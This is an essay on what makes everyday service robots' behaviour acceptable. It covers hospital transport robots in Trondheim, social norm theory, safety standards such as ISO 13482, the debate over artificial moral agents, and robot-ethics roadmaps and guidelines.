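# Acceptable behaviour for everyday robots in care, public spaces and other domains

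## What everyday robots do and what a norm is

Everyday robots are robots that work among people who are not trained to operate them. They carry linen through hospitals and groceries along pavements, scrub station floors, guide visitors and vacuum living rooms. Such a robot can behave badly without injuring anyone. Philosophers, roboticists and social scientists disagree about where the standards for its behaviour should come from.

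In 2006, St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim, Norway, brought in 21 transport robots, long steel boxes on wheels that move rubbish, food and medical equipment. One day a nurse was in a lift with a patient from the recovery ward when a robot needed it. The robots originally had priority over every other user, so the nurse and patient had to get out in the basement and wait until the robot had finished. The nurse told the story to researchers from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and Norwegian SciTech News reported it in *An automated box on wheels*. The robot hit nobody, and nothing in her account suggests that it malfunctioned, but a human porter who did the same for a trolley of laundry would have been expected to justify it.

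The robots are also loud. They order people out of the way in broad local dialect, in a centre that houses both a maternity service and a children's cancer department. A father who had just learned that his child's cancer was terminal came across a robot stuck between some trolleys, repeatedly ordering them to move, and it made him smile. He described it to the researchers as a bright moment in a dark time. Another parent might have found the same noise unbearable. Marianne Fostervold and her colleagues were studying how people got around the hospital's new buildings, and people kept bringing up the robots in open interviews. The stories are therefore good evidence that the robots' behaviour mattered to people, but not of how often the robots caused trouble.

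### The robots in use in 2026

Industry statistics use the term "service robot" for robots that do useful work for people outside industrial automation. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reported that suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025. Of these, 117,500 (47%) were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots came next (mostly machines that guide people, give information or put a remote person on a screen), followed by cleaning robots. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots, most of them for domestic chores. Sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) came to about 7,000, and many of their uses still require a person to steer the robot remotely.

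These figures are sales in one year, not robots in service, and they come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year. The federation strongly discourages comparisons between editions, such as comparing the new total with the almost 200,000 professional robots for 2024 in its earlier release, *service robots see global growth boom*. Its categories also do not match everyday robots exactly. For example, transport and logistics includes robots in warehouses closed to the public, where hardly any untrained people meet them.

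Hospitals show why the numbers are rising. NEURA Robotics projects that one of its robots for moving empty beds can save staff more than 1,300 hours a year, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. The article also describes robots carrying specimens, medicines and equipment at HCA Florida JFK Hospital. In *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), Relay Robotics advertises robots that call lifts and ride between floors without human help, and cites a 99.8% delivery success rate from a 2025 pilot. This is the vendor's own figure and it measures only deliveries, so a robot could score perfectly even if it took a lift that a nurse and patient needed.

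### Machine ethics and robot ethics

Two fields of study deal with cases like this, and their names are easy to mix up. Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour meet ethical standards. Robot ethics, or roboethics, is the wider study of how people should design, sell, use and treat robots. (Usage varies: some writers keep "roboethics" for the way people behave towards robots.)

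In the Trondheim lift, machine ethics would cover what the robot should do when it finds a patient inside, and how it could recognise that the person was a patient. Robot ethics would cover whether the hospital should have installed machines that override its nurses, who is responsible for the delay, and whether anyone consulted the staff. It also covers how people treat robots, such as whether it is wrong to kick one.

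The two overlap more than the definitions suggest. Nothing in the story indicates that the robot weighed the nurse's need against its own errand. People had already settled that question by giving the robots priority over all other users. A machine's apparently bad decision may therefore have been made by its designers or owners.

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) set out the Three Laws of Robotics, but serious academic work on robots and ethics began only around 2000. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle reports that his search of literature databases found 41 academic works linking robots and ethics from before 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009 and 170 from 2010 to 2014. He treats an iron that switches itself off as the simplest form of machine morality, because it prevents harm to the user. He argues that a robot that makes its own decisions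 among people needs a grasp of norms as well as such safety functions.

### Four kinds of rule at a lift door

According to Malle, norms guide people in what to do, let them predict what others will do, and settle who does which task. Several different kinds of rule can serve these functions. Entering a lift is a simple example that shows how they differ.

A legal rule is one that a public authority sets and can enforce. Suppose the law forbids loading a lift beyond its rated weight. If a robot and its full trolley together weigh more than that, the robot breaks the rule by entering the lift, even when nobody is around.

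A moral norm is a rule that people take to hold whatever others do or expect. A plausible example is that one should not hold up a sick person for the sake of clean linen. People who accept this norm would still think it wrong to do so even if every robot in the building did it and the staff had stopped complaining.

A social norm is a rule that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others expect it of them. For example, people waiting for a lift let those inside come out, then let whoever has waited longest go in first. A robot that drives through the waiting group breaks this norm. It breaks no regulation and may cause no harm, but the people waiting have reason to feel slighted.

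Some norms are mere conventions, whose only purpose is to have everyone do the same thing. If people in one building wait to the right of the doors and leave the left side free, waiting on the left would work just as well. A robot that waits on the wrong side causes no problem beyond being in the way until it moves.

One action can satisfy some of these rules and break others. A robot carrying blood for an emergency operation has a good moral reason to jump the queue, even though this breaks a social norm. A robot that gives way to every person all morning is polite but fails to deliver the ward's clean sheets. Malle points out that people know a vast number of norms and also know when they may break one because another overrides it. He mentions the roboticist AJung Moon, who was developing a method to find out what particular groups think a delivery robot should do when a person wants the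 same lift.

The lines between these kinds are blurry. Standing on one side of an escalator starts as a convention and becomes a social norm in a city where enough people get annoyed with those who block the other side. Malle's account of how children learn rules includes a rough test for telling the kinds apart. Children notice a regularity, see someone depart from it and watch how others react. A severe reaction indicates a strict rule, while a mild reaction or none indicates a habit people follow for convenience.

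### Social norms as mutual expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of what holds a social norm in place in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Take a rule for a certain type of situation within a certain population. On her account the rule is a social norm there if enough people know that it exists and applies to that situation, and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

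- they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation);
- they believe that enough others expect them to follow it, and may be prepared to punish them if they do not (a normative expectation).

People's preference for following a social norm is conditional. A visitor who lets others out of the lift first would stop doing so in a building where everybody pushed in, or where nobody minded. Social norms differ from similar rules because they depend on both expectations. Someone who keeps to the right of the doors needs only the empirical expectation, since all that matters is where the others will be standing. Someone acting on a moral norm needs neither, because the preference to follow it does not depend on what others do.

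A norm can therefore also exist when hardly anyone obeys it. For example, everyone waiting for a crowded lift at visiting time may be willing to let a wheelchair user go first if the others do too, but press forward because they doubt the others will. An observer who recorded only their behaviour would wrongly conclude that no such norm existed.

This is awkward for a robot's designers, because cameras record what people do and not what they believe about one another. In 2015, Malle thought that software could pick up regularities in behaviour well enough, but that judging how strongly people respond to a violation was a greater challenge. Some norms leave almost no trace in ordinary footage because they require people not to do something. Software that interprets video has improved a great deal since then, but how often people do something still doesn't show whether they expect it of one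 another.

Bicchieri's account fits people, who have beliefs and preferences. A delivery robot may not have either in the ordinary sense, so it makes more sense to speak of a norm-compliant robot, one designed to recognise and follow the norms of its setting. The people around the robot still hold the expectations that make up the norm, but they may not have any about robots. Most adults know what to expect of a porter at a lift door, but someone who meets a delivery robot there for the first time may have no idea whether it will wait and no firm view on whether it should.

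### Institutions, roles and domains

What people expect at a lift door depends on who is standing there, and that brings in some larger units.

An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that organises a social activity. A queue is a small institution that lets people share access to something without a fight. It has a rule about order and a few recognised exceptions, and it continues as people join and leave. Hospitals, families and road traffic are larger institutions. Some researchers describe institutions with formal models that a robot's software can use.

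A role is a position within an institution that carries its own duties and permissions. A hospital porter, for example, may enter wards that a visitor may not, and must make way for a patient on a trolley. The robots at St. Olavs did a porter's work but did not have these duties. They had priority over nurses for the lift, and it is hard to think of a human role in a hospital with so broad a permission, except perhaps that of a team running to a cardiac arrest.

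A domain is a field of activity with its own purposes, roles and norms. Residential care, for example, exists to look after people's health and to give them a home. Its roles include resident, carer and visiting relative, and its norms include knocking before entering a room. A domain can contain many institutions, which in residential care include individual care homes and the families who visit them.

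"Hospital" may be too broad a heading for a list of norms, because units within one hospital can react very differently to the same robot. *Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot, found that the post-partum units made it part of their routines and social life. Staff in the medical units, who had less tolerance for interruptions and more clutter in their corridors, resisted it. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that repeats staff remarks second hand, quotes a worker on a post-natal ward who called a delivery robot "my buddy". Others complained that it announced its arrival while they were on the telephone, and one objected that "It doesn't have the manners we teach our children". Some admitted to kicking it. The robot's maker, Aethon, was using the study's findings to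 improve its design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*.

### What "acceptable" can mean

People who call a robot's behaviour acceptable may be making any of three claims, which call for different evidence.

They may mean that people tolerate it. We can see toleration in how people behave, such as when staff keep working alongside the robot and nobody files a complaint or kicks it. It is the easiest of the three to observe but also the weakest, because people put up with a great deal when they have no alternative. We can infer very little about what the nurse in the basement thought of the arrangement from the fact that she waited.

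A stronger claim is that people endorse the behaviour once they know what the robot does and why, and have had time to think it over. Finding this out takes long interviews or organised discussion, and reflection can make people more or less accepting. A relative who hates the noise of a cleaning robot at night might accept it after learning that it keeps infections down, while a patient who enjoys a talkative robot might like it less after learning that it passes on what she tells it.

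The remaining claim is that the behaviour can be justified to the people it affects. A survey cannot settle this, because it is a matter of argument. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the best-known philosophical treatment. Very roughly, it holds that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts, including those of bystanders, who are affected by a robot but neither bought it nor chose to use it. Even if a large majority is content with the robot's behaviour, that alone does not answer the objection of the one patient who is stuck in the basement.

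Roger Søraa, who led the Trondheim study, thinks the pushy dialect made the robots funny and so helped people accept them, as Norwegian SciTech News reports. It may well have helped people tolerate the robots, and perhaps even grow fond of them. But it does not justify the robots taking over a lift, and Søraa does not claim that it does. He thinks this may seem a small matter, but that the robots should not be able to do it when sick patients need a lift.

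## Safe behaviour and acceptable behaviour

A hospital robot can take a lift that a patient is waiting for even when all its safety functions are working properly. Mobile robots commonly have an emergency stop, a protective stop and obstacle avoidance. Engineers design these functions to prevent injury, mostly by preventing collisions, and they do not determine who should have the lift.

### Stopping and steering

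An emergency stop is a halt that a person triggers, usually by hitting a red button on the robot's body. The signal overrides every other command, whatever the person's reason for stopping the robot. The motors lose power, either at once or after controlled braking, and the robot stays still until somebody resets the button and then separately restarts it. An emergency stop works only if someone sees the danger, knows about the button and can reach it, so it may not help a pedestrian who has never seen the robot before.

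A protective stop halts the robot automatically when its sensors detect a hazard. Typically, a laser scanner measures the distance to everything around the robot many times a second, and the control system brakes if anything enters a zone set by the designers. The robot keeps its task in memory so it can continue once the zone is clear. The stop depends on whether something is close enough for the robot to hit.

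The distance at which a robot must start braking for a person depends on its speed. A robot with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a travels vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. A hypothetical robot moving at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, travels 0.8 metres. It takes 1.3 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres. The robot would therefore have to start braking nearly three metres away to be standing still before they meet. On a busy pavement, somebody is almost always within three metres, so designers have to accept slower robots, smaller zones or frequent stops.

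Obstacle avoidance makes protective stops rarer. The software maps nearby objects, estimates where the moving ones will be in the next few seconds, compares possible paths and picks one that leads towards the goal without a collision. It repeats this process with fresh data. Engineers usually keep the protective stop as a backup in case the software picks a bad path.

A robot can make these calculations without distinguishing a surgeon from a pillar. The gap between two people in conversation counts as free space if the robot fits through it, although researchers in social navigation are trying to change that. A robot that avoids a collision by stopping in a doorway or on a dropped kerb may also leave a wheelchair user unable to get past.

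### ISO 13482 and the Machinery Regulation

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", and the European standards body CEN (2014) lists three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots (such as wearable ones) and robots that carry people. Manufacturers have to deal with each hazard through safe design, protective measures and information for use. For example, they might round off a sharp edge, add a protective stop for the remaining risk, and warn users in the manual about whatever is left. The aim is to reduce risk to an "acceptable level", but this refers to the risk of harm, not whether people can accept what the robot does.

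The standard allows robots to touch people, since a robot that helps someone out of bed has to do so. According to ISO's guidance on applying the standard (ISO, 2019), some of the requirements were new because they allow close interaction and contact. The standard mainly covers hazards to people, but includes hazards to domestic animals and property "where appropriate" (ISO, 2014). It excludes toys, medical devices, flying robots and robots faster than 20 km/h.

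The 2014 edition still appears to be in force. In June 2026 its successor, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was listed as a final draft in the approval phase. In September 2026 the StandICT.eu catalogue still listed the 2014 edition as the latest published version.

An earlier draft, which ISO (2024) circulated for comment, gives some idea of what will change. It drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts. It also has headings for mental stress, people's awareness of robots and autonomous decisions. But the scope remains "limited primarily to human safety", so a robot could presumably meet the standard and still make a nurse and her patient leave a lift to make room for it.

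Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021) argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition falls short even on safety. They say it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it implicitly assumes that homes and offices present the same hazards as public places. They point to crowds, social norms (including the distances people keep from one another) and people who misbehave around robots. They want ISO to fill these gaps or write a separate standard.

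Ignoring social norms can get people hurt. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (2021) describes a traveller in a powered wheelchair hurrying to a closing gate, with a humanoid robot following behind with the luggage. Some teenagers come up to touch the humanoid. It stops to avoid harming them and loses its wireless link to the wheelchair, and the traveller misses the plane. In another scenario, the humanoid politely touches the shoulder of a person blocking its way and asks to pass. She turns abruptly and knocks it off balance. It throws out its arms to recover, and in the chain of reactions that follows, the wheelchair jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly bystander's foot.

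These scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often such things happen. The missed-plane scenario does show that a protective stop can protect one person while disadvantaging another, and the stop itself involves no weighing of their interests.

European Union law will soon go somewhat further. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Where people share a space with a machine, manufacturers will have to prevent dangerous contact and take account of the psychological stress the interaction may cause. Where relevant, they must also design the machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and an outside body will have to assess some safety components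 that rely on machine learning.

This covers more than physical injury. But the duty to communicate planned actions applies only to operators, not to passers-by on the pavement. A robot that always jumps the queue but moves calmly might also cause very little stress.

### Harm while the safety functions work

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz thinks safety functions will never be enough. His paper *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* gives several examples that he calls hypothetical but not unlikely. In one, a warehouse worker about to dash past a delivery robot comes so close that its obstacle avoidance makes it stop suddenly, and the worker runs into it. In another, a vacuum robot starts moving with a cat on top, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off. In a third, a realistic baby doll cries so convincingly that the toddler playing with it starts crying too.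 These robots cannot detect the harm they have caused, so they cannot learn to avoid it.

The warehouse and cat examples support Scheutz's conclusion less than they seem to, because both involve kinds of physical injury that engineers know how to deal with. Once designers have thought of the worker, they can make the robot brake more gently or signal that it is about to stop. They can also make a vacuum robot start slowly. These changes improve safety without requiring the robot to reason morally.

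The doll is a harder case because it is meant to cry. Scheutz's example of a care robot is also harder, because a protective zone would not stop an owner, after months of daily help, from growing deeply attached to a machine that cannot return the feeling.

His best example is a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. The person wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine, but the connection is down. The medicine would be harmless, and the robot has that information, so it can either break the rule or leave the person in pain.

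Scheutz also explains why adding a list of forbidden actions would not be enough. The robot may then do nothing, which can be just as bad. If its programmers forbid doing nothing as well, there may be no permitted action left. They could tell it to pick the option that scores highest on its ordinary measure of success, but that measure may give no weight to pain. He suggests that a human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether they could later justify breaking the rule.

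### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Even a simple robot can follow a norm that has nothing to do with human safety. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles along with crumbs, but *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for one that would not. Students at Bendel's Swiss university were to build a prototype.

The design is a decision tree. While vacuuming, the robot checks whether anything is in its path and, if so, whether it is an animal and how big the animal is. A cat is too large to suck up and needs no special treatment, but for a ladybird the robot stops and may alert the user. To recognise a ladybird, it would combine colour sensors, pattern recognition for the spots and image recognition for the whole animal, since a piece of pizza can also be red and spotted. Bendel annotates the branches with the moral, economic or technical reasons for them, so that anyone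 can see what the designers assumed.

He admits that the moral assumptions are crude and that not everybody shares them. For example, some people buy a vacuum cleaner partly to get rid of spiders. He answers that manufacturers can sell different models, and that in a home or garden the robot can follow its owner's morality. This is his reply to those who claim that moral machines are doomed without a global ethics.

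Letting the owner choose the model works for a living room robot because hardly anyone else has a stake in how it behaves, although a couple may disagree about what it should do with spiders. It wouldn't work for a delivery robot on a pavement, because the people in its way did not choose the model.

### Whether a robot needs ethics of its own

Suppose a care robot brings a resident her nine o'clock tablets and finds her asleep in her chair. She slept badly last night. The only carer on the corridor is helping somebody who has fallen. The robot can stand a metre away without touching anyone, and its safety functions allow it either to wake her or to let her sleep.

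In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that people can trust flexible machines acting on their own only if they can be confident that the machines' behaviour satisfies appropriate norms. "This goes beyond traditional product safety", they wrote, in a passage that Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, quote with approval. Put together with Scheutz's reasons, the argument runs roughly as follows:

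1. Everyday robots act without a person approving each action, and their designers cannot foresee every situation.
2. In some situations every option, including doing nothing, may harm or wrong somebody.
3. Safety functions and simple rules fixed in advance will not settle all of these situations well.
4. Robots will end up in such situations anyway, because banning autonomous robots is unrealistic.
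5. So robots need some ability to take moral considerations into account.

A machine with such an ability is usually called an artificial moral agent. On this view, the robot should recognise that waking the resident is a moral matter and weigh her rest against her treatment. This seems to be what a good carer does, but it is much less clear how to build a robot that can do it. Scheutz concedes that nobody yet knows exactly what human moral competence consists of.

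In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins reject the idea that a machine needs moral reasoning merely because it works where something moral is at stake. If the worry is harm, they argue, people need safe, well-designed machines. They place the burden of proof on those who want artificial moral agents, and hold that commercial development of such agents should stop until someone has met it.

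The care home could follow their advice by deciding in advance which medicines the robot should wake her for. Staff could put an instruction beside each medicine in a table: wake her for a Parkinson's drug that has to be taken on time, let her sleep if it is only a vitamin tablet, and call a carer for anything else. This would cover most evenings, and the table would be far easier for the home to check than a robot's reasoning about sleep.

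But whoever fills in the table has to decide how much an hour's sleep matters compared with taking a tablet late, and whether the resident gets a say. These decisions are not about safety as ISO 13482 uses the word. If "good design" is broad enough to include them, part of the disagreement is about what to call them. The table will also leave out some cases. For example, the resident may have asked the robot this morning to wake her at nine whatever happened, because her daughter was going to ring.

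Winfield and colleagues respond to a related objection, that the "ethical" robots built so far are only "safety plus" machines. They give the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. This keeps the child safe, but the act is also moral because of the passer-by's intention. They grant that robots have no intentions, but argue that a robot embodies the intentions of its designers.

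I don't think this reply undermines van Wynsberghe and Robbins's argument. A lift door that reopens when it touches an arm also embodies its designers' good intentions, and nobody thinks the door needs to reason about ethics.

 

The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey grants that moral competence is needed in situations where someone has to understand the social context and there is no single correct answer. But she disputes that robots must end up in such situations, because people decide where to put robots and remain responsible for what the robots do there. She accepts that trying to build ethical machines may teach us something about ethics, but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of roles that demand moral competence. This would rule out many roles, even bartending, since she doubts that a robot could judge whom to refuse a drink.

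For the sleeping resident, this could mean a robot that takes the tablets to the nurses' station and never enters her room. The carer who is busy with the fall then has to bring the tablets herself. A robot that enters and calls the carer whenever it finds someone asleep only partly solves the problem, because somebody has still chosen to let the resident sleep and the tablets be late until the carer comes.

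Scheutz's point that a ban is unrealistic does not count against Sharkey's position, because she wants to restrict robots only in certain roles and does not object to useful robots elsewhere. Technical progress may be a stronger objection. Sharkey made her case in the late 2010s, when software was far worse at interpreting speech and video. A current robot might well recognise that the resident is asleep and retrieve what she said about her daughter. That would not show that it could reliably give her request the right weight, or that someone would be answerable for its mistakes.

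Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply to critics of artificial moral agents in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). They conclude that there are strong reasons to keep developing these agents responsibly, but they want to ask which sort of agent suits which context and purpose instead of whether to build them at all. For example, a care home might let a robot weigh a resident's stated wishes against her need for rest when the tablets are routine, and require a carer for everything else. This is more useful than a general yes or no, though somebody still has to decide which cases are routine.

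In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Adam Poulsen and colleagues, including Winfield and other machine ethicists, reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They disagree about the reasons for developing artificial moral agents that van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticise, but agree that the scientific study of such agents is valuable. One could accept this and still want to keep the products off the market for now.

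They also use the term broadly enough to include machines designed merely to avoid unethical outcomes. By that definition, the robot with the medicine table is already an artificial moral agent, even though van Wynsberghe and Robbins could call it good design. The two sides disagree about the resident whose daughter is going to ring. One would have the robot fetch a carer, while the other would have it work out that her request takes priority over the table. Either way, someone has to decide how much a resident's wishes count in that home.

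## What robot-ethics roadmaps and guidelines ask of a robot

Since the early 2000s, research networks, funding councils, standards bodies and the European Parliament have published documents on how robots should fit into human life. Some of the requirements in them are values, such as dignity or privacy. Many are duties on the people who design, sell or operate robots, such as keeping a log of what each robot did. The rest, which are the fewest, are rules for the robot's own conduct, such as announcing what it is about to do. Someone programming a robot needs these rules most.

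Two cases show how far the documents get:

- A care-home resident refuses her medicine and asks the robot that brought it to keep quiet.
- A delivery robot meets a wheelchair user on a pavement too narrow for both.

### Who wrote the documents, and for whom

The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. In 2006 he coordinated a workshop in Genoa, funded by the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), to draw up a roadmap for the subject. The organisers chose participants for their earlier work on such questions, their interest in applied ethics and their "cross-cultural attitude". Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006) draws on more than 50 scientists and technologists and looks about ten years ahead. He wanted parliaments, laboratories, industry and the media to develop it further, and said it was not a declaration of principles because the group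 had no standing to issue one. He also wrote, in the year St. Olavs Hospital brought in its transport robots, that practical ethical cases had not yet affected robotics.

In September 2010, two British research councils held a retreat for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science. They drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots, and seven messages to the robotics community. The rules went online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them with minor corrections. The drafters offered the rules as a basis for debate, not as fixed laws.

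The British Standards Institution (BSI) incorporated these rules into BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design and application of robots, published in 2016. Engineers, safety experts, academics, ethicists and philosophers helped to draft it, according to FMLink's *BSI standard tackles ethical hazards of robots*. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. For the latest edition, BSI (2023) updated a table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* is intended mainly for designers and managers and costs £232.

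The European Parliament was writing for lawmakers, and in 2015 its legal affairs committee set up a working group to draft civil law rules (*European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the Parliament). In February 2017 the full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil law rules on robotics*). In the resolution, Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a directive.

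IEEE, the international engineers' association, publishes a series of standards on ethics in intelligent systems, numbered from 7000. The most relevant here is IEEE 7007, a set of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts and how they relate. IEEE (2021) offers it "without considering any particular applications" to developers, and to engineers and ethicists who need a common language.

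The newest document, *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), began with a week-long seminar in September 2023 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* that the participants voted in several rounds on which concepts to include. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues published the 2025 roadmap for researchers, policymakers, companies and civil society groups, and they admit that they mostly represent the Global North and "WEIRD" research contexts (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The participants came from universities, research institutes and a few companies, and none represented an organisation of care residents or disabled people.

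This narrow range could matter because families in different countries may well disagree about, for example, whether a daughter should hear that her mother refused her tablets. One East Asian text, the Fukuoka World Robot Declaration, issued in Japan in February 2004, predates all of these documents. Veruggio quotes it and recommends spreading its spirit among roboticists, but it consists of only three expectations: that robots will be partners to human beings, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society.

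### Values

Veruggio lists thirteen principles as headings, without defining them, including human dignity, informed consent, privacy, confidentiality, and "benefit and harm". He notes that cultures and religions differ over what dignity, freedom and privacy mean. Several of the principles are relevant to the refused medicine, but the headings alone are not enough to decide which should take priority.

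Araiza-Illan and colleagues define their values, which makes them easier to apply. They name four rights (dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety) and four values for robotics to promote (trust, fairness, accountability and sustainability). From these they derive requirements of transparency, understandability and predictability. They define privacy to mean that people should be able to share sensitive information only with those they choose. This supports keeping the resident's secret, as does autonomy, since refusing a medicine is a way of acting on one's own wishes. Concern for her health may support telling a nurse, but their definition of safety covers only threats from robots, and the threat here would come from the missed dose.

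The paper does not rank the values by priority, which is sensible for a general document. If privacy always came first, a care robot would stay silent while a resident went without her heart medicine for a week, and if health always came first, it would report every vitamin tablet she skipped. But a designer still has to program what the robot does when values conflict, and the paper lists resolving these conflicts as a gap that will take a long time to fill.

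The roadmap's definition of fairness is more helpful for robots on the pavement. It requires robots with a broad impact to behave in ways that everyone affected has sufficient reason to accept, even people whose interests lose out. This is close to Scanlon's test. A wheelchair user who would have to reverse to the last dropped kerb has a much stronger objection than a customer whose pizza arrives two minutes late, so the robot should back up. The roadmap does not spell out this conclusion, which depends on the robot being able to reverse safely.

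The philosopher Helen Beebee warned at the seminar against relying too heavily on fairness. According to Fisher and colleagues, she argued that fairness is about treating people equally unless there is a justification for treating them differently, and that this is only one way of behaving well. A robot that reported every resident's refusals would be fair in this sense but might still betray them.

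The European Parliament's resolution has an annex with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, based on four principles familiar from medical ethics. Two of them are beneficence, which means robots should act in people's best interests, and autonomy, which means people should be able to make an informed and uncoerced decision about how they interact with robots. These two principles conflict when someone refuses medicine, and the code has no rule for choosing between them. Parliament also warned in the resolution itself that replacing human contact with robots could dehumanise care. That is a reason to have a carer bring the tablets, but it does not help decide what a robot already in the room should do when the person refuses them.

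### Duties on designers and operators

Most of the recommendations in these documents are for people to carry out, not robots. Veruggio addresses nearly thirty recommendations to standards committees, legislators, scientists, psychologists, consumer organisations and others. For robots in the home, he wants updated safety standards, attention to privacy in legislation, and monitoring of the mental health of lonely people who depend on artificial environments. For robots in health care, he recommends a joint committee with bioethicists and "high security and reliability". His chapter on outdoor robots covers mining, farming, road vehicles and mine clearance, but not pavements, and its recommendations are mostly about the effects on nature.

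Some of his proposals would still be useful there. He suggests that standards committees consider requiring robots to carry identification numbers and a recorder like an aircraft's black box. He also proposes that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee correct behaviour, which works only if they can already tell what correct behaviour is.

The five British rules are similar. In short:

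1. Designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are responsible, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Designers should make robots safe and secure, as with other products.
4. Designers should not use the illusion of emotions and intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
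5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

In their commentary on the rule about law and rights, Boden and colleagues imagine a case very similar to the resident's, in which a robot collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to hospitals. They say designers must balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and control over their own life, such as the ability to refuse treatment. They suggest keeping data only for a limited time and providing off-switches. A time limit would do little for the resident, though, if the nurse hears about the tablets within a minute.

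For a delivery robot, the rule about legal responsibility matters most. The drafters preferred the British system for cars, which have a registered keeper, to the one for dogs, which had no register of owners. They thought a register might be needed especially for robots that roam outside the home. A wheelchair user whose way was blocked by a robot could then look up its operator and complain afterwards, though the register would not help her get past it at the time.

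In *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (2017), Gning, Davis and colleagues reviewed the five rules with future research in mind. They found that the rules overlap and questioned whether they are sufficient.

BS 8611 adapts the methods of safety engineering. Winfield and Winkle quote its definitions from the 2016 edition, in which an ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. That edition lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception, loss of trust and breaches of confidentiality, in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Designers identify the hazards their robot poses, judge the risks and then look for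 ways to reduce them.

The definition of risk is slightly odd because it includes severity in a probability. Engineers usually estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm separately, then combine the two. The difference matters for secrets because a robot may betray a confidence very rarely, but a single betrayal could end a resident's trust in the home.

Winfield and Winkle show how the method works on RoboTed, an invented talking teddy bear with a child-minder mode that lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. A child might tell the bear a secret without realising that her parents can hear. She might also tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say in person, when nobody is listening. Winfield and Winkle propose that the bear use its own synthetic voice only when it is operating by itself, so that the child can tell the difference. They also worry that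 parents would rely too much on the child-minder mode, and conclude that the designers should probably remove it.

A care home could use the same method. Its staff would note that a resident may confide in the robot believing that nobody else will hear, and could reduce this risk by telling her beforehand what the robot reports, so that she can decide what to say in front of it. But staff couldn't use the method to decide whether the robot should report refusals, because both reporting and silence can cause ethical harm. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, and that the process is subjective. They want design teams to consult a wide range of potential users instead of relying on their own judgement. In *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, BSI warns that its proposed remedies may not be sufficient in every scenario.

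The IEEE standards deal less directly with the robot's behaviour. IEEE 7000 gives engineers a process for addressing ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. IEEE 7007 formalises concepts in four areas, which IEEE RAS's *RAS standard receives IEEE SA emerging technology award* lists as norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the management of ethical violations. A software supplier might use these concepts to record that a robot has a duty to report refusals and that it failed to report one. The supplier would first have to find out whether the care home wants the robot to have that duty.

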